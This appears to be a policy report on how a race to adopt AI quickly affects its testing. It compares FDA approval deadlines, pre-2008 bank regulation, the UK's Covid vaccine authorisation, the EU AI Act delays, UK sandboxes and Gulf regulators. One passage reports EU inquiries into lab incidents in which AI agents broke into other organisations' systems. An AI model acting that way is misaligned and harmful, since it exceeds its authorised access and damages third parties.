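The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines since the 1990s, partly because of comparisons with friendly countries. Researchers identified an American "drug lag" in 1973, according to *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs*. By the late 1980s, the drug industry often complained that new drugs reached patients sooner abroad, especially in Europe. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Lagging Indicators* describes the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 as partly a response to this complaint.

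The comparison with Britain was misleading. Hamilton (1996), an official at Congress's audit office, told senators that the British agency reported an average of 56 working days to assess a new drug, while the FDA reported about 20 months. But the British figure covered only the first of several steps. For 11 drugs that both countries approved between 1986 and 1992, the median times were about 23 months in the United States and 20 in Britain. In the most recent figures then available, the American median was 18 months and the British 30. The FDA had also already been speeding up, with the average approval time falling from 33 months for drugs submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992.

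The 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on nine out of ten applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why such a system might reduce care. The regulator they studied faces the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency quickly loses money, but a poor decision may not come to light for years, if ever, and its consequences for the agency are uncertain.

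The deadlines changed the timing of approvals. In data on 1,034 drugs, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in its eighth. There was no such peak before the law.

It is less certain whether the rush harmed patients. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, against 3% of other drugs. They counted a safety problem as severe if the FDA later added a black-box warning, its strongest, to the drug's label or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. The FDA objected to errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that a correction that July changed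 the figures to 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had missed many as well. Five more warnings among the other drugs would raise their rate from 5% to about 7%, so the argument over individual drugs mattered.

The 2011 study covered a longer period and allowed for differences in disease, novelty and company experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and his co-authors suspected that the FDA was rushing the final stages of review, when it settles the label and plans how to manage a drug's risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough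 for Safety* that this study too contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and further controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. A drug with worrying trial results might take longer to review and also cause more harm, with or without a deadline.

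Broader evidence makes the safety effect more plausible. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.64% of them in December, more than twice the 8.3% that an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. No explicit quotas or bonuses explained the pattern, so a prominent date seems to be enough to make officials hurry. The UAE should therefore expect many launches in the weeks before April 2028. But officials can hurry like this without a foreign competitor, so it is harder to attribute their haste to races among allies.

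The deadlines may have been worth it anyway, because sick people also gained from earlier access to good drugs. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Some of that drop came from funding for more staff rather than from deadline pressure. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) looked at 843 applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, advised relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. A government that wants to adopt AI quickly could likewise hire more testers.

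### London and New York before 2008

Before the financial crisis, London and New York competed for banks, share listings and trading. By law, Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had to consider the country's competitive position. In 2005 the finance minister, Gordon Brown, told business leaders that regulation should have "not just a light touch but a limited touch". A year later he said Britain had been right not to copy the American crackdown on company accounting.

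In January 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer published a report in which the consultancy McKinsey warned that New York was losing ground to London, partly because of Britain's approach to regulation. Two months later the City of London Corporation published the first Global Financial Centres Index, with London narrowly ahead of New York. Politicians in both countries could now cite competition from the other as a reason to regulate banks more lightly.

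British officials later blamed this competition for part of the regulatory failure. In 2010 the Treasury listed excessive concern for competitiveness among its causes. The FSA's 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland described sustained political pressure to regulate lightly and to protect London's position. The FSA had a motive to share the blame with politicians, but the politicians' own speeches support its account.

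Other official reports put more weight on ideas than on rivalry. The Turner Review, which the FSA's chairman published in 2009, criticised the belief that markets correct themselves and that a bank's managers usually know its risks best. In the United States, the majority report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) called the crisis avoidable and blamed decades of deregulation, weak supervision and reckless firms. It did not treat competition with London as a main cause. The FSA's own auditors found its supervision of Northern Rock, the first British bank to fail, seriously inadequate. But Northern Rock was mainly a domestic mortgage lender, so lax supervision of it did little to attract business from New York.

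Competition between friendly financial centres probably made an existing preference for light regulation harder to challenge. A supervisor who asked a bank difficult questions could look like a threat to London's success, and failing to ask them looked bad only if the bank got into trouble. Parliament left competitiveness out of the new regulators' objectives in 2012, then brought back growth and international competitiveness as a secondary objective in 2023.

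### Britain's first Covid vaccine

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020. It was the first regulator to authorise a Covid vaccine based on the results of a full-scale trial. The United States followed on 11 December and the EU on 21 December. Russia had registered a vaccine in August, when its publicly known trials had included only 76 people, and named it Sputnik V after the Soviet satellite.

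Single-market rules still applied in Britain until the end of that month. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, credited Brexit for the speed, but the MHRA's head, June Raine, said the agency had used a provision of European law that lets any member state temporarily authorise a medicine in an emergency. France or Germany could have done the same, but EU governments preferred to wait for a joint decision. The common rules therefore allowed one country to go first without forcing the others to follow.

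The evaluation was thorough. Researchers randomly gave half of the trial's roughly 43,000 participants the vaccine and the other half a placebo. Of the 170 people who fell ill with Covid in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The MHRA, advised by an independent expert commission, saved time by reviewing data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, and by having several teams work in parallel. The vaccine would easily pass the four-question test for AI systems.

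Some experts doubted this at the time. The European Medicines Agency said that its slower procedure required more evidence and checks. Anthony Fauci, the leading American infectious-disease official, suggested that the British had been less careful, then apologised. The American and European regulators soon authorised the same vaccine after their own reviews, which is good evidence that the MHRA had not lowered its standards much, if at all. The MHRA's monitoring also worked. On the first day of vaccinations, two health workers with a history of serious allergies had severe reactions, and the MHRA warned people with similar histories the next day.

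British ministers were as pleased to be first to approve the vaccine as any government promoting AI. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said it showed that Britain was a better country than France, Belgium or the United States. But this rivalry could do little to weaken the evidence, because Pfizer and BioNTech had set the rules for analysing the trial in advance, and the MHRA could not have beaten Washington by making the trial smaller. A finished trial isn't complete protection, since the FDA's ordinary drug reviews also start from finished trials. But the MHRA had no fixed date after which it would lose fees, so if it had found a problem in the last week of November, it could have taken another week.

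The MHRA also had more reason than the bank supervisors to fear a mistake. Millions of people would receive the vaccine within weeks, and the public would know who had authorised it, whereas a bank supervisor's mistake could stay hidden for years while profits rose. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, people could judge the MHRA on care as well as speed.

An AI system in a welfare office usually lacks these protections. There is often no finished trial when the minister announces a launch date, so the ministry has to run one itself and can easily shorten it before it starts. Wrong decisions may also be scattered among thousands of claimants who don't know about one another. A ministry that wants to be first can still copy much of what the MHRA did. Before announcing a launch date, it can decide what evidence it needs. It can also pay for enough testers to work in parallel, and publish error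 rates soon after launch so that its officials have as much to lose from a bad system as from a late one.

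## Whether regulators loosened or delayed rules

In the EU's single market, one member state's approval of most regulated products counts in all 27, so the others can't wait as France and Germany could when Britain authorised a Covid vaccine in December 2020. A member state can't set lower product standards than the others, but it can enforce the shared standards less strictly, and a company can look for the most lenient regulator.

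### How a bad approval spreads

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe and far beyond. To do so it needed a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products for the whole market. Most notified bodies are private, and manufacturers pay them and may choose one in any member state. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland in Germany.

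For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland examined the company's quality system and design documents, but it announced its visits in advance, and staff hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. The French regulator found the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women in some 65 countries had PIP implants. An official British review concluded that these implants were roughly twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of lasting harm to health.

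PIP committed fraud, and there is no sign that it picked TÜV Rheinland for being lenient. The weakness was in the common rules, which every member state relied on. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves, unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

A separate danger is that companies can shop for a lenient certifier. Suppose 20 notified bodies can certify a product, and each has a 5% chance of passing a particular bad one. If their mistakes are independent, a company that can try them all has a 64% chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.95²⁰). In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a hip implant with known faults, and found a Czech notified body that was prepared to approve it.

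The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now carry out surprise audits of manufacturers, and manufacturers may not apply to more than one body at a time for the same device. The stricter checks created a queue. In 2023 lawmakers gave existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, because there were too few notified bodies and hospitals risked losing products they needed. Lawmakers later gave a similar reason for delaying the AI rules.

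Companies can also influence which regulator they get by choosing where to put their European headquarters. Under EU data protection law, the authority in that country leads on cross-border cases. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, partly for tax reasons. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After other countries' authorities objected, their joint board made the Irish authority reconsider, and in 2021 the fine rose to €225 million.

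AI for public services is harder to move between countries than a medical implant, because a program that sorts Dutch benefit claims needs new rules and data before it can sort Polish ones. A Polish ministry in a hurry might wrongly treat the Dutch program's record as a reason to skip its own trial.

### Who checks an AI system under the AI Act

For most AI in public services, the AI Act does not require a check by a notified body. The supplier of a high-risk system for welfare claims checks its own product against the law's requirements, signs a declaration and enters the system in an EU database. A ministry that builds its own system counts as the supplier and does these checks itself. Of the listed sensitive uses, only biometric ones such as face recognition can require a notified body. AI inside a product that already needs a notified body, such as many medical devices, goes through that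 product's usual checks.

Once the duties apply, a supplier must test a high-risk system before launch, using measures chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. The supplier must also check the system's data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, a public body must assess how doing so could affect people's fundamental rights.

These duties cover two of the four questions in the test for sufficient evaluation fairly well: whether anyone tested the system on its task, and whether the depth of testing matched the possible harm. They only partly provide for independent review, because an authority can demand the documents but doesn't have to look at them. They don't require a comparison with the existing way of working, so a welfare office could comply with the whole Act without knowing whether its program makes fewer mistakes than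 its caseworkers.

Each member state must appoint market supervision authorities, which can demand documents, test systems and order suppliers to withdraw unsafe ones. An authority that finds a dangerous system on sale in several countries must tell the others, and if nobody objects to its measures within three months, they must all act. A correction can therefore spread through the single market as an approval does, provided that at least one authority is checking systems.

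In the Act's regulatory sandboxes, a participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. Since the main requirements still apply, an EU sandbox is more likely to add testing than to replace it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's high-risk duties for uses such as welfare, hiring and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days before that date and amended the rules to postpone them. It made dozens of changes, which affect evaluation in different ways.

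| Change | Effect on evaluation |
|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, not August 2026 | Postponed by 16 months |
| Duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, not August 2027 | Postponed by 12 months |
| Member states must have a sandbox running by August 2027, not August 2026 | Postponed by 12 months |
| AI in machinery leaves the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028 | Moved |
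| The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose supplier also made the underlying general-purpose model | Moved from national authorities to the EU |
| AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety | Slightly reduced |
| Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer ensure a sufficient level | Reduced, though this concerns training more than testing |
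| More suppliers and users may process sensitive personal data to look for bias | Made easier |

The last change could help public buyers. Checking whether a permit system treats ethnic minorities worse usually requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law makes difficult. Lawmakers gave tools for public permits and licences as an example. But they allowed these checks and did not require them, and two EU data protection bodies wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias could do serious harm, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*.

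The transfer to the AI Office makes it harder for companies to choose a lenient regulator. A company that builds a product on its own general-purpose model will answer mainly to one authority in Brussels, wherever it is based. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise most organisations that use such products, including welfare offices.

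For public buyers, the delay is longer than the 16 months suggest. Under the original Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Lawmakers kept that final date. But by moving the start of the duties, they let another 16 months' worth of new systems into the exemption. For a public-sector system whose design stays the same, the dates work out as follows:

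| System first launched | Must comply under the old dates | Must comply under the new dates | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | August 2030 | August 2030 | None |
| October 2026 | At launch | August 2030 | 46 months |
| November 2027 | At launch | August 2030 | 33 months |
| January 2028 | At launch | At launch | None |

If a ministry launches a system in July 2027 on a three-year contract and then replaces it, the system will never have to meet the high-risk requirements. For that ministry, the delay in effect removes the duty to evaluate the system.

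The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so suppliers have a good reason to put a first copy on the market before 2 December 2027. Drug approvals bunched before the FDA's deadlines, and AI launches may well bunch before this one. After that date, a supplier that finds a fault has a reason not to fix it thoroughly, because a significant design change ends the exemption.

Other rules still apply in the meantime. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions and requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data beforehand. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. Lawmakers softened the duty to ensure that staff understood AI after it had applied for more than a year, but the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is otherwise right that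 they rolled back nothing already in force.

### Why the EU delayed the duties

The stated reasons for the delay are practical. European standards bodies were late writing the technical standards that show suppliers how to comply, and many member states were late setting up the authorities and notified bodies that check compliance. Lawmakers concluded that starting on time would raise costs too much and make the duties hard to apply.

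The Omnibus mentions competitiveness as a reason for asking standards bodies to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. It does not name any rival country, friendly or hostile.

A legal preamble is weak evidence of political motives, because its drafters want reasons that will stand up in court. References to competitors were easier to find in the debate before the Omnibus. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, compared the EU mainly with the United States and China in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, had asked for a two-year delay. American pressure on EU rules may also have mattered. But the EU has not promised to adopt AI faster than any particular country, so the Omnibus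 can't be the result of a first-mover goal in the strict sense.

The best argument for the delay is that the rules would have started too early, before the standards were ready. Careful suppliers would have had to guess how much testing was enough, then perhaps repeat it when the standards came out. A careless supplier could have signed its own declaration, knowing that its country had nobody to check it. The sixteen-month delay could therefore lead to better evaluation if standards bodies and governments use the time. Lawmakers told the Commission to have guidance and other support ready before the new dates.

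But the delay also excused governments that had failed to appoint authorities on time, while public bodies were being urged to use more AI. The data protection bodies had warned about the delay in a joint opinion in January. They supported simpler procedures but insisted that simplification must not "lower the protection of fundamental rights" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026, press release). According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, they accepted the grounds for postponement but worried about its effect on people's rights while the technology was changing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to keep the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, and to make any delay as short as possible, according to *EDPB*, published by Croatia's data protection authority, AZOP.

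The critics got some of what they wanted. The Commission had proposed a movable deadline, which the data protection bodies thought could undermine legal certainty (Reed Smith), and lawmakers replaced it with fixed dates. The Commission had also wanted to stop registering systems that have a listed sensitive use but that their suppliers judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the register for these systems and shortened the form. Registration helps independent review because outsiders can't question a supplier's judgement about a system they don't know exists. However, the exemption for systems already on the market grew, although critics had opposed it since 2021.

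### Tougher rules for AI developers

The EU gave public buyers and their suppliers more time but became stricter with the companies that make the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand evaluations of leading general-purpose models and restrict those that pose significant risks, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher (Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026)). These powers came from the original Act, and lawmakers did not change their starting date.

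The Commission used them within a month, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia after hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called this its first regulatory move under the Act. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an inquiry into the incidents, in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

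Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, partly because it exempts some research and testing before a product goes on sale. If that exemption applies, the Commission will have little power over a company whose tests cause damage.

EU lawmakers also used the Omnibus to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for these purposes and general image tools that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The law firm Paul, Weiss connects the ban with investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into images made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. The same law postponed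 duties for welfare systems, whose mistakes are much less visible than the Grok scandal.

The EU has relaxed only some of its AI rules. But strict supervision of OpenAI does little to protect people when a badly tested program built on one of its models processes their benefit claims.

The Commission regulates these companies and also hopes to be their customer. In May 2026 its officials planned to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). There is no evidence that this softened its enforcement, and the inquiry a few months later suggests it didn't.

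### What a British sandbox could suspend

The British government wants sandboxes that go further than the EU's. Under its planned Regulating for Growth Bill, ministers could temporarily change or switch off laws that they think hold back innovation, so that approved businesses can try new products on real customers. Its *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) says that officials would identify a legal barrier and ministers would legislate for a sandbox. Businesses would then apply, agree on the scope and safeguards, and run their trials while regulators monitor them. If the evidence shows the change is safe and effective, ministers could propose making it permanent for everyone.

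The UK's AI Growth Lab would bring several regulators together to oversee trials of AI products that current rules obstruct. Under the original proposal, each participant would need a licence setting out what it may do, how much risk is acceptable and what it must report. The Lab could stop a trial at once. Ministers could not suspend consumer protection, health and safety, fundamental rights, intellectual property or workers' protections, according to the law firm RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. In later guidance for businesses, the government promises to maintain "standards and protections" but doesn't repeat the list.

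That leaves procedural rules as the most likely to be suspended. The government gives the example of planning, where a typical housing application creates up to 4,000 pages of documents and can take 18 months to approve. Officials want to see whether changing the rules would let AI shorten this (UKTN (2025)). A rule that a planning officer must personally read every objection might only add delay, but it might also be the only point at which somebody notices that the AI has processed one incorrectly.

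In its response to the proposal, Responsible AI UK, a research programme, wanted a longer list of laws that could not be relaxed, including data protection principles, equality law and environmental standards. It would rather help companies understand existing rules than suspend safeguards. It also warned of "risk washing", in which a company could, for instance, advertise its time in a sandbox as proof that its product is safe.

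The sandboxes could still increase evaluation, because participants have to collect evidence under supervision. Outside a sandbox, a company that breaks no current rule can launch an AI product without showing anyone its test results. The government also promises to share what it learns. But the guidance doesn't require a comparison with the existing way of working, or mention whether members of the public must agree to take part. Because these trials use real customers, some harm could happen before the evidence is available.

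Small trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose that a product seriously harms one customer in 2,000. A trial with 1,000 customers has a 61% chance of finding no harm at all. If ministers then make the rule change permanent and a million people use such products, about 500 will be seriously harmed. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the trial would need about 6,000 customers. Companies in a sandbox have volunteered and are closely supervised, but a permanent change would apply to careless companies too.

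None of this has loosened a rule yet. The Growth Lab announced in June is only advisory and starts with legal services, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). An advisory sandbox gives guidance within existing law. In September the new finance minister, John Healey, promised that the stronger powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

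The timing suggests that the G7 goal did not create these plans. Britain's technology department, DSIT, published *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence, in October 2025, three months before Kendall announced the goal. The Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to speed new technology through regulation, dates from 2024. Kendall credited it with helping a drone service deliver blood to a London hospital and street-sweeping robots start trials in Milton Keynes. She and Reeves later presented both projects as part of the effort to lead the G7, which may have given them more political weight.

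But the government did use competition with friendly countries to justify the sandbox powers, though the change it proposed was a supervised trial. It said the current system was "undermining the UK's competitive edge" while the United States, China, Singapore and Canada were speeding up trials and regulatory reform (Pinsent Masons). All but China are partners, and the United States and Canada belong to the G7. The government also presented Singapore and Canada as models, claiming that their schemes had raised investors' confidence and brought products to market sooner, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

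The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments too readily give up safety rules to win an AI race. He thinks this is a mistake because leads don't last. The gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, while a country that dismantles its rules may go without them for much longer. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. His evidence is mostly about AI development in the United States and China, not adoption, but a lead over Canada in AI adoption would probably not last any longer.

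### Growth duties and Britain's missing AI law

The same bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth. Pinsent Masons reports that it would do so "without undermining regulators' core objectives", such as safety. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the government wants to align regulators better with its economic priorities. Britain's bank supervisors had to consider competitiveness before 2008, and officials later blamed that pressure for part of the supervisors' failure.

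Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, doubts that the new duty will make a real difference to regulators' decisions. He gives the bill a modest chance of making some regulators less risk-averse and a fairly good chance of helping rules adapt faster, but expects it to make the system more complex.

Supporters of reform reasonably object to the existing burden of regulation. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue that government departments face constant pressure to regulate, while businesses, consumers and public services bear the costs. Per employee, the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time on compliance as medium-sized ones. If paperwork makes a small company give up on a better diagnostic tool, patients lose out. Useless requirements would be worth removing for these reasons even if Britain had no competitors.

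Healey has also told the government to "embrace risk when it needs to" and told ministers they don't always have to hold a public consultation. His examples were a railway and the microchipping of cats, which took nearly five years although 99% of respondents had supported it at the start. Dropping a consultation on AI could remove an early chance for disabled people or caseworkers to point out a problem that technical tests would miss.

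Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions, and the change is already in effect. Until recently, an organisation could make an important decision about someone entirely by computer only in a few situations, such as with that person's consent or specific legal authority. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, seven months before the G7 goal, allows such decisions more widely, as long as the people affected are told about them, can contest them and can ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Supporters can point out that the old rule encouraged officials to approve a computer's decisions without really reading them. But the new law moves some of the checking from before a decision to after it, and relies on the person affected to complain.

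Britain still has no general AI law. By December 2025 the government had postponed a planned AI bill indefinitely, according to IFOW's *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025). Figueiredo's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (May 2026) noted that the new legislative programme promised sandboxes but left wider questions about AI regulation open. Industry groups liked the sandboxes but complained that businesses still lacked clarity.

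Ministers have given different reasons for not legislating. At his party's conference in September, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that Britain's copyright law and shortage of data centres already prevented anyone from building superintelligence there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued. Narayan's argument is also about developing AI, so it doesn't address people affected by a council's software.

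The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a reason that matters more for adoption when he told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. A government that wants to adopt AI quickly needs suppliers, and most of the leading ones are American. Reynolds worries more that companies in an allied country will stay away than that France will get ahead. The EU has a much bigger market, so it can impose strict rules with less risk of losing suppliers. Common rules also give its members bargaining power that Britain gave up when it left.

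But the British government is also seeking new powers over these companies. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have moved in the same direction as the EU, supervising developers more closely while giving more freedom to the organisations that use their products.

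### Gulf governments as regulators and customers

Gulf regulators had fewer AI rules to loosen. At the end of 2025, no member of the Gulf Cooperation Council had a general AI law like the EU's. Each state relied on data protection law, rules for particular industries and statements of principle.

The UAE's 2021 federal data protection law exempts government data and government bodies that process personal data, so a private clinic in Sharjah has legal duties that a federal ministry with far more records does not. The UAE's 2024 AI charter calls for safety, privacy and human oversight but sets no penalties. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, has had binding rules since 2023 for companies that process personal data with AI, but these don't apply to the ministries that the cabinet has told to introduce AI agents.

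The rules that matter for those ministries are the cabinet's own instructions on pilots and phased rollout. Officials may follow these more faithfully than they would a law that no regulator enforces. But the cabinet also set the deadline, and its taskforce both drives the project and checks progress. Similarly, the federal regulator for telecommunications and digital government promotes the digital services it helps to regulate. A 2018 law also gives the cabinet its own form of sandbox, by letting it grant temporary licences for new technology that existing law doesn't cover.

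Saudi Arabia has stricter law, but its data protection regulator has a similar lack of independence. The data protection law, fully enforceable since September 2024, covers public bodies as well as companies. The Saudi Data and AI Authority supervises it, but also leads the national AI strategy, runs major government data systems and reports to the prime minister. It would have to investigate itself if one of its own systems treated people unfairly. Its AI ethics principles are voluntary. Medical AI gets more independent scrutiny, because the Saudi Food and Drug Authority, which doesn't run hospitals, has to authorise medical devices before sale.

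Combining the roles of promoter and regulator has advantages. The people who run government systems understand them better than a small outside regulator would, and a cabinet with authority over every ministry can order them all to stop as well as to launch. Europe has not fully separated the roles either. The European Commission both promotes AI adoption and enforces the AI Act, although companies can challenge its fines in court and national authorities must by law be independent.

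No Gulf government appears to have relaxed a testing rule to be first. This is weak evidence of caution, because the UAE had no binding rule on testing public-sector AI to relax. The federal audit body, the UAE Accountability Authority, is separate from the taskforce. If the cabinet gave the authority the results of every pilot and let it delay a launch, a body that isn't responsible for meeting the 2028 deadline could stop a bad system.

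## What British public bodies bought, tested and stopped

In January 2026, Kendall announced the goal of making the UK the fastest AI adopter in the G7. If that goal made public buyers careless, their testing should have become less thorough since then. No official body measures how well departments test AI from year to year, but auditors, MPs and campaigners have recorded which checks the government dropped and which it strengthened, and there are published evaluations of several systems now in use.

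### Technology buying before the goal

The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) reviewed a decade of government computer projects and found that pressure to deliver quickly could lead departments to sign contracts before they understood what they needed. Departments could also make an investment case without checking in detail that the technology would work, which understated the technical risks. Some digital specialists joined a project only after the contract was signed. Five large programmes ran a combined 29 years late and more than £3 billion over their original forecasts.

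The auditors drew 14 recurring problems from 11 of their earlier reports, and one of them, "trying to be world-leading", is close to a first-mover goal. Electronic tagging of offenders is probably the clearest case. In 2017 the audit office criticised the Ministry of Justice for setting out to develop a world-leading ankle tag without doing enough to establish the case for it. The ministry closed the original programme in 2022, eight years after it should have delivered. Trying to lead the world has probably harmed British buying before, though the ministry wasn't racing any particular country and its poor relations with suppliers also did damage.

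*Use of AI in Government* (2025), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, reports that 37% of 87 government bodies surveyed for a 2024 audit had deployed AI, and 70% were piloting or planning it. The committee found that the technology department, DSIT, had no system for collecting lessons from the pilots, so one department could repeat another's failed trial without knowing it. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, which left few people to run tests.

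The committee still did not want the government to slow down. Its MPs check public spending, but they too felt pressure to hurry. Ten months before Kendall's announcement, they wrote that "in a world of fierce competition, we cannot stand by", without saying who the competitors were.

### The checks that weakened

For years, departments needed approval from the centre of government for digital spending above a threshold, once as low as £100,000. Reviewers checked whether a project followed digital standards and whether another department was already paying for the same thing, according to the Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6*. They could stop a weak project, but they didn't test whether an AI system made good decisions. In March 2025 DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee that it was strengthening these controls for high-risk AI, and the committee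 asked for an update.

On 1 April 2026 the government abolished the controls. Departments now approve most of their own digital spending, as the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026) explains. The Treasury steps in only if a project exceeds the department's spending limit or looks novel or contentious. If a project will cost more than £5 million over its lifetime, the department must add it to a central list. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for government technology, helps departments check the risky projects on the list.

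Officials still expect departments to check projects at three levels, including a review by an independent body. But they leave the process to each department and invite it to remove steps that add little. They also warned that project teams may think the end of central control means they no longer need internal checks.

A £3 million program to flag suspicious benefit claims could affect hundreds of thousands of people without appearing on the central list, unless its department chose a lower threshold.

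The G7 goal didn't cause the abolition, even though the abolition came less than three months after Kendall's announcement. The government had published the plan with its budget in November 2025, before the goal existed. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office makes major revamp spend controls commercial and technology* describes an earlier loosening that let departments with suitable review boards approve their own spending. *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework* (2026) states the aims as faster decisions and better value for money. The change does, however, leave fewer people outside a department who can object when it is rushing.

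Officials also dropped a plan to publish guidance on buying AI responsibly. The *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) says they wanted a "more modern, interactive user experience" on the AI Knowledge Hub, a website where public bodies share advice and examples. The hub may well help buyers more than another document would, and it partly addresses the MPs' complaint about lost lessons. But an auditor can hold a department to a published standard more easily than to web pages that keep changing.

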